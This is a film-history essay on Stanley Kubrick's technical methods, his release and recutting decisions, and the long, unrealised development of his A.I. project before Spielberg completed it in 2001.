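The lens Kubrick found was a Zeiss Planar with a focal length of 50 mm and an f-number of 0.7. The f-number is the focal length divided by the width of the opening that admits light, so the opening was about 71 mm wide. That is twice as wide as the opening of an f/1.4 lens with the same focal length, and because the light reaching the film depends on the opening's area, the Planar admitted about four times as much. Zeiss' *(Probably) the most famous lens in the world comes back home* (2022) reports that ten were made, six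 of them for NASA. The company has found no evidence for the popular story that NASA used them to photograph the dark side of the Moon.

In 1972 Jan Harlan, Kubrick's executive producer, bought a lens made for still photography, and he later bought two more of them. Its rear element had to sit about 4 or 5 mm from the film. Most film cameras have a mirror in that space to let the operator see through the lens. Kubrick owned an older type without a mirror, a Mitchell BNC, whose operator lined up the shot by sliding the camera body sideways. Ed DiGiulio (1976), in *Two Special Lenses for "Barry Lyndon"*, explained how his company fitted the lens to this camera. His engineers took out one of the camera's two shutter blades and machined the body inward so that the other could move back towards the film. They also added a switch that locked the camera body until the operator had unscrewed the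 lens by nine full turns, because sliding the body any earlier would have smashed the glass.

The lens was also hard to focus, because at such a wide opening only a thin slice of the scene is sharp, and an actor who leans forward can drift out of it. DiGiulio used a very fine screw thread, so the focus ring took two full turns to go from infinity to five feet. Kubrick then complained that a single 50 mm lens was too limiting. An adapter made for cinema projectors turned one of the other lenses into a 36.5 mm lens, which takes in a wider view. Kubrick didn't use a still wider 24 mm version because it distorted the picture too much.

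DiGiulio asked why Kubrick did not use an ordinary fast lens and a little extra lamplight. Kubrick replied that added light would look artificial and that he wanted to show the old houses as they really were at night. Ordinary candles alone were too dim, so some had three wicks, and the laboratory developed the whole film for longer than normal, which effectively doubled the exposure.

Kubrick used some artificial light in *Barry Lyndon*, according to Alcott, although many people believe he used none. The production built no sets and filmed every interior in real houses in Ireland and England, sometimes with tourists walking past in the corridor. In winter the daylight lasted from about nine until three, but the crew wanted to work from eight until seven, so Alcott shone lamps through plastic sheeting on the windows to imitate daylight. In one dining room with five windows, he made all the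 light come from a single direction because it looked better than the natural light.

For *The Shining* (1980), from Stephen King's novel about a winter caretaker who goes mad in an empty hotel, Kubrick used the Steadicam, which Garrett Brown had invented a few years earlier. A film camera normally needs wheels or rails to move smoothly, because a hand-held camera jolts with each step. The Steadicam hangs the camera from a sprung arm attached to a harness that the operator wears. The arm absorbs the operator's steps, and counterweights keep the camera level. Brown could follow a boy on a tricycle round the hotel corridors, or run after him through a snowy maze, where rails would have been impractical or visible in the shot. Brown thought *The Shining* was the first film to use the device fully.

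### Many takes and a gasworks

Kubrick was already known for shooting scenes many times, but *Barry Lyndon* made him notorious for it. He often asked for 20 or 30 takes on that film, and for 70 or 80 on *The Shining*. Jack Nicholson, who played the caretaker, called him "quintessentially perfectionist", according to The A.V. Club's *Primer*. Other actors found the repetition confusing and frustrating. Kubrick told *Rolling Stone* in 1987 that the numbers rose when actors had not learned their lines, since nobody can work on the emotion of a scene while trying to remember the words. That is unlikely to be the whole reason, because he also let the cast of *The Shining* extend the script and sometimes improvise, which suggests that he used some takes to find out what a scene should be.

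He was also reluctant to stop for the weather. During filming of the scene in *Barry Lyndon* where Barry buys his son a horse, the sun kept going in and out. Alcott left the camera running and adjusted the aperture by hand during the shot, where most crews would have cut and waited.

*Full Metal Jacket* (1987), based on Gustav Hasford's novel *The Short-Timers*, follows American Marines from training to the battle for the Vietnamese city of Huế. Kubrick shot it in England, using a derelict gasworks at Beckton, in the London Docklands, as the ruined city. The production brought in about 200 palm trees at a reported £1,000 each and ordered thousands of plastic plants from Hong Kong. Kubrick relied on natural light and had the Steadicam operated less steadily than usual to make the fighting look like newsreel footage. Shooting ran from August 1985 to September 1986, including a five-month stoppage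 after a car accident injured R. Lee Ermey, who played the drill instructor. The film cost $17 million and took more than $30 million in its first 50 days.

### Release, withdrawal and recutting

*A Clockwork Orange* (1971), from Anthony Burgess's novel, is about Alex, a young gang leader whom the state conditions to feel sick at the thought of violence. It received four Academy Award nominations, including best picture. In Britain, newspapers connected it with a series of crimes, and Kubrick received death threats. He had the film withdrawn there, and nobody could see it legally until its re-release in 2000, the year after his death. Kubrick had enough power over Warner Bros. that the studio gave up the British income from a successful film for more than 25 years.

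*Newsday*'s film critic, Joseph Gelmis, recorded nearly three hours of conversation with Kubrick in 1972, while *A Clockwork Orange* was in cinemas. Kubrick talked about the film's moral questions, Alex's unsettling charm and how home viewing might change cinema-going. The television channel TCM has used excerpts in a podcast and will release the whole recording on 7 January 2027, according to Cinema Sentries' *TCM and Criterion Present Rare Stanley Kubrick Interview in Full* (2026).

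*Barry Lyndon* lost money despite the attention Kubrick gave its release. It cost $11 million, more than four times what Calley had first agreed to. Heavy rain had disrupted the shoot in Ireland, and in 1974 death threats from the IRA made Kubrick move the production to England. The film took $9.5 million in America. Warner Bros. needed about $30 million to make a profit, because cinemas keep part of the ticket money and the studio also pays for advertising. The film did well in France and won four Academy Awards, including one for Alcott's photography.

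Kubrick kept changing *The Shining* after it opened in America on 23 May 1980. Five days later he removed a closing scene in a hospital. Reviews were mixed, and for the European release a few months later he cut around half an hour from the 144-minute film, as Hudson recounts in *Kubrick Season*. Both versions are his own work, and both are included in Criterion's *The Complete Kubrick*, a 2026 box set of all thirteen features in new high-resolution restorations.

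It is harder to say whether Kubrick finished *Eyes Wide Shut* (1999), his adaptation of *Traumnovelle* starring Tom Cruise and Nicole Kidman. After about 400 days of production, he sent a cut to America, where Warner Bros. and the two stars watched it on 2 March 1999. He died of a heart attack at his home in Hertfordshire on 7 March, aged 70. His assistant Leon Vitali oversaw the remaining work, and the film opened that July.

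Larry Smith, the cinematographer of *Eyes Wide Shut*, says in SlashFilm's *Nearly 30 Years Later, Stanley Kubrick's Final Movie Is Finally, Actually Finished* that Kubrick left the colour grading, the adjustment of colour and brightness from shot to shot, incomplete and that other people finished it "in the chaos after he died". Smith had left two weeks before the end of shooting and took no part in the editing or grading in 1999, so he is a better source on how he himself wanted the film to look than on what Kubrick would have changed. He supervised the new restoration, using a Warner Bros. print as a colour reference but relying on his own judgement for the final choices, and removed a camera assistant's reflection from a bathroom scene. Some viewers object that the restoration is too dark. Kubrick had recut both *2001* and *The Shining* after their first screenings, so he might well have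 made further changes to the editing of *Eyes Wide Shut*.

### Plans that fail

Several critics have looked for one story behind these very different films. Hudson quotes Nathaniel Rich's essay for the Criterion box set, which collects three versions. In James Naremore's, a Kubrick film is "the story of how a carefully constructed plan fails". *The Killing* fits this almost perfectly. The robbery goes to plan, but at the airport a small dog runs in front of a baggage cart, the suitcase falls open and the money blows away. In *A Clockwork Orange* the government's cure for Alex works so well that it drives him to attempt suicide, and the embarrassed ministers have to undo it.

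*Eyes Wide Shut* fits the pattern of failed plans less well because its main character hardly has a plan. Bill, a New York doctor, wanders through two nights of sexual opportunities. A patient's death takes him to one woman and a chance meeting takes him to another, but a phone call from his wife interrupts him before anything happens, as The New Republic's *What Stanley Kubrick's Last Film Reveals about His Oeuvre* recounts. The A.V. Club makes the broadest claim, that nothing in Kubrick's films goes according to plan. *2001* is a strong counterexample, since HAL's mission fails but whatever the aliens intended with the monoliths appears to succeed. Geoffrey O'Brien's version, that the films are about failed attempts to control the future, fits more of them, but it would also fit most tragedies.

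### The lengthening gaps

The gaps between Kubrick's films grew after *2001*. *A Clockwork Orange* followed after three years, the next three films after gaps of four, five and seven, and *Eyes Wide Shut* after twelve. He released ten features up to 1975 and three in the rest of his life. Fenwick blames the slowdown on the freedom Kubrick had won. With no deadline and nobody to overrule him, he could ask to see every option and then drop the project. In the mid-1980s he set up a company, Empyrean Films, to hire people to read hundreds of novels. In late 1988 it produced at least six reports on *Traumnovelle*, a book he had been considering for some twenty years.

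Freedom cannot be the only cause, because he made *A Clockwork Orange* under the same terms in about two years. He and Harris had already abandoned at least seven projects in the 1950s, but back then he needed the next film to earn a living and moved on quickly.

Fenwick's argument is most convincing for the last gap, when Kubrick divided his time between the A.I. project and *Aryan Papers*, a Holocaust film based on Louis Begley's novel *Wartime Lies*. From 1991 to 1993 Harlan spent months in Eastern Europe negotiating permission to shoot, and Warner Bros. announced a release for the winter of 1994. Kubrick gave the project up in late 1993. Many accounts attribute this to competition from Steven Spielberg's *Schindler's List*, which opened that December. That may have been decisive, but Kubrick had not settled the script, cast or locations by then, and even after governments had agreed to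 the shoot he was still sending Harlan to look at other places.

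## The artificial intelligence film, 1976–2001

The A.I. project, which filled much of the last gap between Kubrick's films, began with "Supertoys Last All Summer Long," a story of about 2,000 words that the British science-fiction writer Brian Aldiss published in *Harper's Bazaar* in 1969. It is set in an overpopulated future where couples may have a child only if they win a permit in a weekly government lottery. While Monica and Henry Swinton wait to win, they live with a small boy, David, and a talking teddy bear. David cannot understand why he fails to please his mother, and he asks the bear whether he is real. "Nobody knows what 'real' really means," it tells him. The reader learns only at the end that David is a robot too. According to Bangor University's *AI at 25* (2026), Kubrick saw the story as a modern version of *Pinocchio*, Carlo Collodi's tale of a wooden puppet who longs to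 be a real boy.

### Aldiss and the Blue Fairy

In a footnote to his 1973 history of science fiction, Aldiss called Kubrick "the great SF writer of the age". Aldiss (1999) recalled in *A script odyssey* that Kubrick came across the footnote and rang him, and that they met for lunch in July 1976. After *Star Wars* came out, Kubrick asked Aldiss what sort of film could earn as much while letting him keep his reputation for a social conscience. In August 1982, the summer of Steven Spielberg's *E.T.*, Kubrick wrote that he still thought "Supertoys" was a fine beginning for a longer story, but that his subconscious didn't really work on things it did not own. Aldiss signed a contract that November. As he understood it, he would get about $2 million if he and Kubrick were the only writers of the finished script, and nothing if anyone else contributed a few lines.

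*Stanley Kubrick, Brian Aldiss and A.I. (Part One)*, a set of excerpts from John Baxter's biography of Kubrick, dates this contract to before *The Shining* and says that Kubrick sacked Aldiss for going to Florida, because the contract forbade him to leave Britain without permission. The letter of August 1982 rules out that order of events, though the sacking may have happened later in the decade.

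Kubrick wanted a moving, dreamlike fable, and he gave Aldiss an illustrated *Pinocchio* to work from. In February 1983 Aldiss faxed him a linking episode, "Taken Out", which Kubrick called brilliant. Nothing Aldiss wrote afterwards pleased Kubrick as much. One treatment strayed into espionage and Russian intelligence. Kubrick told him to forget about narrative and find six or eight "non-submersible units", meaning episodes strong enough to carry a film with little to connect them. According to Baxter, they found two.

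The work lapsed, then revived after Kubrick read *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec treats intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Aldiss came back and wrote a version in which Monica has a son of her own and the sea has drowned New York. He also sent David to Tin City, a slum where old robots work as slaves until they fall apart. Aldiss thought they were finally making progress, but Kubrick dropped Tin City overnight and returned to the Blue Fairy, the spirit who helps Collodi's Pinocchio. Aldiss wanted a new myth about the future and thought a fairy was backward-looking. They parted in 1990. In his autobiography, quoted in Locus Online's *SF in film and TV* (1999), Aldiss counted 328 pages of notes and storylines that Kubrick never used. The drowned city and Monica's son, however, stayed in the story.

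### Bob Shaw's six weeks

Kubrick gave Bob Shaw, a novelist from Northern Ireland, a six-week contract to combine "Supertoys", *Pinocchio* and *Mind Children* into one story. He told Shaw that the key was a minor detail in Aldiss's story, a robot serving man that Henry Swinton's company has just launched. A week later Shaw read out a treatment built around this character, and Kubrick asked what all this stuff about the butler was. Kubrick then turned down every storyline Shaw offered and asked for sample pages of script, which Shaw felt he could not write without a story. Halfway through the contract, Kubrick sacked Shaw for going to a science-fiction convention without permission, then took him back for the last three weeks. Nothing in Shaw's account suggests that Kubrick kept any of his ideas.

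Aldiss remembered Shaw as his successor, but the scholar Filippo Ulivieri dates Shaw's work to 1989, before Aldiss's return. Aldiss's son Tim summarises the lecture in which Ulivieri says this in *Brian Aldiss, Supertoys, and the Long Shadow of Kubrick's A.I.* The next writer started in March 1990, which left little time for both men in the first weeks of that year, so at least one of them must have been working in 1989.

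### Ian Watson's ninety pages

Kubrick's assistant Tony Frewin found Ian Watson by asking specialist booksellers which science-fiction writer had the most bright ideas. Watson's *Plumbing Stanley Kubrick* gives the fullest account of working on the project. Kubrick gave him *Mind Children* and *Pinocchio*, and described the film as a picaresque robot version of *Pinocchio*. The only work by Aldiss or Shaw that Kubrick would show him was the original story. Watson was to write 12,000 words for $20,000 and could do whatever he liked with the material.

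Watson delivered the story in three weeks. Kubrick rejected it within minutes of their next meeting, but he liked Watson's approach and asked him to continue at a weekly rate. Warner Bros. had paid Shaw $600 a week, with another $40,000 due if his work led to a film. Watson pointed out that a magazine would pay him about $1,500 for a story written in a week, and that he could also sell the reprints. An hour later the studio offered him $3,000 a week and a possible bonus of $100,000. Baxter reports Watson's boast that he earned "an eighth of a million pounds". Eight months at $3,000 a week, plus his first fee, comes to about $125,000, so the figure was probably right in dollars rather than pounds.

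From May 1990 to January 1991, Watson wrote scenes each morning and faxed them to Kubrick around noon. They discussed them by telephone in the evening, or Watson spent the afternoon at Kubrick's house. Kubrick found small holes in the logic of a scene until the whole scene no longer worked. A scene he liked could cause as much trouble, because once it settled one matter, he wanted to approach the story from another angle. He asked for very simple, literal dialogue between the robots, to keep them pathetic, and told Watson to watch Peter Sellers as the childlike gardener in *Being There*.

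Watson's most lasting invention was a gigolo robot. He suggested it because David and Teddy were too naive to get far alone, and Kubrick wanted "some GI Joe character" to help them. "I guess we lost the kiddie market," Kubrick said, "but what the hell." According to Ulivieri, Kubrick rejected the great majority of Watson's other ideas, which included borrowings from Arthurian legend and Christian allegory.

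At the end of 1990 Kubrick told Watson to write up the whole story in ninety pages, leaving out some of what Watson considered the best parts. Kubrick then lost interest, but three months later he phoned to say he had mislaid the treatment. When Watson sent another copy, Kubrick called it "one of the world's great stories", paid for a twenty-page synopsis to show people, and said he might just tinker with the story a little.

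The Stanley Kubrick Archive has an 89-page treatment based on this work, which Melia, in *The Post-Kubrickian*, compared with Spielberg's film. With what Watson and the other writers recalled, it gives a fair idea of Kubrick's story:

- David, a robot child built to love, joins a couple whose son is in a coma. The son recovers, and Monica abandons David, telling him that he can come home only when he is a real boy.
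- David sets out with Teddy to find the Blue Fairy and meets Joe, the gigolo, in a shanty town. They pass through Rouge City, a place devoted to sex and wish fulfilment. David ends up under the sea in drowned New York, praying to a figure of the fairy.
- Two thousand years later ice covers the Earth and humanity is extinct. Highly evolved robots wake David, rebuild his home from his memories and bring Monica back.

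In *Stanley Kubrick's A.I. film and my Mind Children book*, Moravec (2001) matched the three parts of the finished film to "Supertoys", *Pinocchio* and his own book, which had suggested that advanced machines might resurrect a human being. Kubrick continued to use Moravec as a source. In 1993 Frewin asked for the draft of Moravec's next book, and Moravec sent chapters until May 1994. Moravec recorded that Kubrick had wanted to speak to him but was too busy. Baxter, however, quotes Aldiss as saying that Kubrick tracked Moravec down in Japan and questioned him by telephone. Moravec's dated notes are better evidence, particularly because Aldiss elsewhere tells much the same story about the head of Mitsubishi.

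### Sara Maitland and the myth

Arthur C. Clarke also tried, with a 1992 treatment that carried the story out into the galaxy. The Ringer's *From Kubrick to Spielberg* (2021) reprints Clarke's remark that Kubrick hated it and asked him to tear it up. In 1994 Kubrick turned to Sara Maitland, a novelist known for dark versions of fairy tales. Spielberg had left a book of her stories behind after a visit. Kubrick called the project "Pinocchio" with her and refused to say who had worked on it before. He wanted the story to feel like a myth, but Maitland told The Ringer that a proper myth has to explain something, and that she didn't think he knew what this one explained.

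Maitland made Monica an alcoholic for whom David mixes Bloody Marys. In her ending, the robots have rebuilt the house, and David is mixing a drink when he hears Monica's voice. The film ends before he turns round. Kubrick insisted that Monica return for a single day and that David watch her fade away. Maitland objected that a hero may fail in his quest, but if he succeeds, he must be rewarded. Kubrick kept his ending, and they stopped working together in 1995.

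Allen (2021), in *Kubrick, A.I., and the Problem of Pinocchio*, studied the archive's treatments from the Watson and Maitland years. He concludes that Kubrick was trying to tell two stories at once, a scientific one about humanity evolving into machines and a myth about a machine that becomes human, and never reconciled them. The first came from Moravec's book and the second from Collodi's, and Kubrick had been giving both books to his writers since Shaw.

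### Drawings and a robot head

Early in 1994, Kubrick hired Chris Baker, a fantasy illustrator who worked under the name Fangorn, to draw whatever Kubrick wanted to see and fax him the drawings. Baker stayed for about two and a half years. Melia counts more than 300 designs from 1994, for the shanty town, the robots and an institute where David's makers work. For Rouge City, Baker mixed Las Vegas, art deco and Egyptian ornament with giant female nudes.

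David was the hard part, because Kubrick wanted a machine that nobody could tell from a real child. He had talked with Aldiss about commissioning an android from a Japanese company. Later he hired Chris Cunningham, a British effects artist, who said in 1999, "I spent the entire year just developing this one robot head." This is the only first-hand account of a test, and it describes only a head. Stories of a finished robot and a shoot in Ireland were press and internet gossip, as was a claim that Kubrick filmed the same child actor for two months every five years.

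The evidence on computer animation is even thinner. After seeing the dinosaurs in Spielberg's *Jurassic Park* (1993), Kubrick decided that the technology was now good enough for his story, and in November 1993 Warner Bros. announced *A.I.* as his next film. A *New York Times* article by Gregory Feeley, quoted by Locus Online, lists "special-effects test sequences" among the work completed, but this does not establish that anyone tried to animate David. Watson, like everyone else, was guessing when he joked in 2000 that a robot boy might still be loitering in Kubrick's billiard room, having proved that animation was the answer.

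### Why Kubrick never shot it

Technology explains the delay up to 1993 much better than the delay afterwards, when Kubrick believed the effects were ready and still did not start. Spielberg's way of portraying David also fits this explanation poorly. Stan Winston, whose company built robots for the film, offered to try a mechanical David, but the idea got no further than sketches. Spielberg cast Haley Joel Osment, aged 11, gave his skin a slight sheen and had him never blink. Kubrick could not easily have cast a child, because he shot so slowly. "The way we worked, the boy would be a teenager," said Jan Harlan, his producer. The drowned Manhattan did need effects that film-makers in the 1980s could not have produced convincingly, but for David, Kubrick's schedule was as much of an obstacle as the technology.

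Kubrick had a complete story that he admired and could have shot by early 1991, although many people blame the story for the film going unmade. Spielberg later filmed something close to it, but Kubrick kept looking for something better. Krämer argues in *Adaptation as exploration* (2015) that Kubrick deliberately developed "Supertoys" in incompatible directions to find the best way of telling it. Watson said of this method that Kubrick knew he wanted something but did not know what it was.

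Ulivieri contrasts the A.I. project with *2001*, where Kubrick and Clarke were still inventing the story during production and practical pressure forced them to decide. The A.I. project put no such pressure on Kubrick, who had the freedom from deadlines that Fenwick blames for the long gaps between his films. Warner Bros., in Watson's phrase, merely hoped for "another movie out of Stanley before he pops his clogs". Kubrick did finish *Full Metal Jacket* and *Eyes Wide Shut* for the same patient studio, but he adapted those from a novel and a novella that already had a beginning and an end. For the A.I. project, as for *2001*, he had only a few pages and had to make up the rest, this time without a production under way.

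In 1995, by Harlan's account, Kubrick concluded that the film was "too much": it needed too many effects and crews, and he would have to hurry before the boy changed. Warner Bros. announced *Eyes Wide Shut* that December. Watson says Baker's job ended because Kubrick could not keep both films going. Watson also mentions an internet rumour that Kubrick made *Eyes Wide Shut* so that the studio would release the money for *A.I.*, but offers no evidence for it. According to Bangor University, Kubrick meant to make *A.I.* next. If so, *Eyes Wide Shut* only postponed the project, and his death in 1999 ended his part in it. It is less clear whether he still planned to direct it himself.

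### The offer to Spielberg

Some accounts put Kubrick's first offer to Spielberg in the mid-1980s and others a decade later. The earlier date rests on Spielberg's recollection, in a documentary on the film's DVD, that Kubrick told him the story in 1984 and that he replied, "This is the best story you've ever had to tell." This recollection doesn't establish that Kubrick asked him to direct the film. Frame Rated, a secondary source, says that Kubrick did ask around 1984, that Spielberg declined, and that Kubrick asked again ten years later.

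The evidence for the 1990s is stronger. Melia and Space.com's *It's been 25 years since 'A.I. Artificial Intelligence'* both date the first approach to 1995, and the treatment Spielberg annotated went back to Kubrick in 1996. Bonnie Curtis, who became Spielberg's assistant in the early 1990s, remembered the two men arguing over which of them should direct. Spielberg had a fax machine put in a closet at home so that Kubrick's messages would not pass through his office. Most likely Kubrick shared the story in 1984 and made a serious offer only after *Jurassic Park*. Rosenbaum's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two reasons for the offer: Spielberg could work quickly enough that a child actor would not visibly age, and he was good with certain kinds of emotion.

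Spielberg resisted taking on the project while Kubrick was alive. After the funeral, Kubrick's family and colleagues asked Spielberg to do it, and a delay to his next film, *Minority Report*, left a gap in his schedule. He wrote the screenplay in a couple of weeks, working from the ninety-page treatment. Kubrick had spent seventeen years on the story since buying the rights.

### Who made *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*

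The film opened on 29 June 2001. Its ending, in which David gets one perfect day with Monica, came from Kubrick's material, though many critics attributed it to Spielberg's sentimentality. Maitland had argued with Kubrick over the single day and lost. Watson said the last twenty minutes were close to what he had written for Kubrick, and that Spielberg had filmed them "without added schmaltz". (*A.I. Artificial Intelligence (2001) as the Spiritual Swan Song of Stanley Kubrick* (Teixeira, 2025) attributes this remark to Spielberg, but the speaker refers to Spielberg by name.)

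Melia found that in the annotated treatment, David's love works a miracle and Monica stays with him for ever, which would make Spielberg's version the harsher of the two. This contradicts Maitland's memory of what Kubrick insisted on in 1994 and 1995. Kubrick may have been considering more than one ending, as Krämer's account of his method would suggest. The far-future reunion in both versions is Kubrick's.

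Critics could make the opposite mistake with the Flesh Fair, a carnival where people cheer the destruction of robots. Watson assumed that Spielberg had added it for action. In 2007 or 2008 Jane Struthers, who was preparing a book on the film with Harlan, told him that the archive held several versions of the scene that he had written and forgotten. Watson searched his old printouts and found the carnival there in essence, including the moon-shaped balloon. Spielberg had gone through the discarded scenes and decided to film Watson's idea, though Kubrick had rejected every version.

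Kubrick left a treatment, not a finished screenplay. Spielberg therefore overstated his case when he said in a 2002 interview, which Teixeira quotes, that the first 35 or 40 minutes came word for word from Kubrick's screenplay. He also wrongly credited Kubrick with the teddy bear, which was in Aldiss's story from the start. The annotations show what Spielberg changed. He cut mainly to speed up the story, removed Monica's cruel promise that David could come home once he was real, and wanted Teddy to be "more of an active conscience". Melia thinks he had in mind Jiminy Cricket from Disney's *Pinocchio*, whereas Kubrick had been working from Collodi. Spielberg also used many of Baker's designs but toned down Rouge City slightly.

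Nobody can compare the film with the one Kubrick would have made, because Melia found no single version in the archive that was clearly Kubrick's own. Maitland had written to ask Kubrick whether his writers were supposed to follow his agenda or put their own stamp on the story. The film grossed $236 million worldwide. Watson received the screen story credit. Aldiss, who had sold Spielberg two further "Supertoys" stories, saw the film in London that September. He told Sweet, in *Brian Aldiss*, that Spielberg had "put a bit of sugar into Kubrick's wine" but had at least finished the film.
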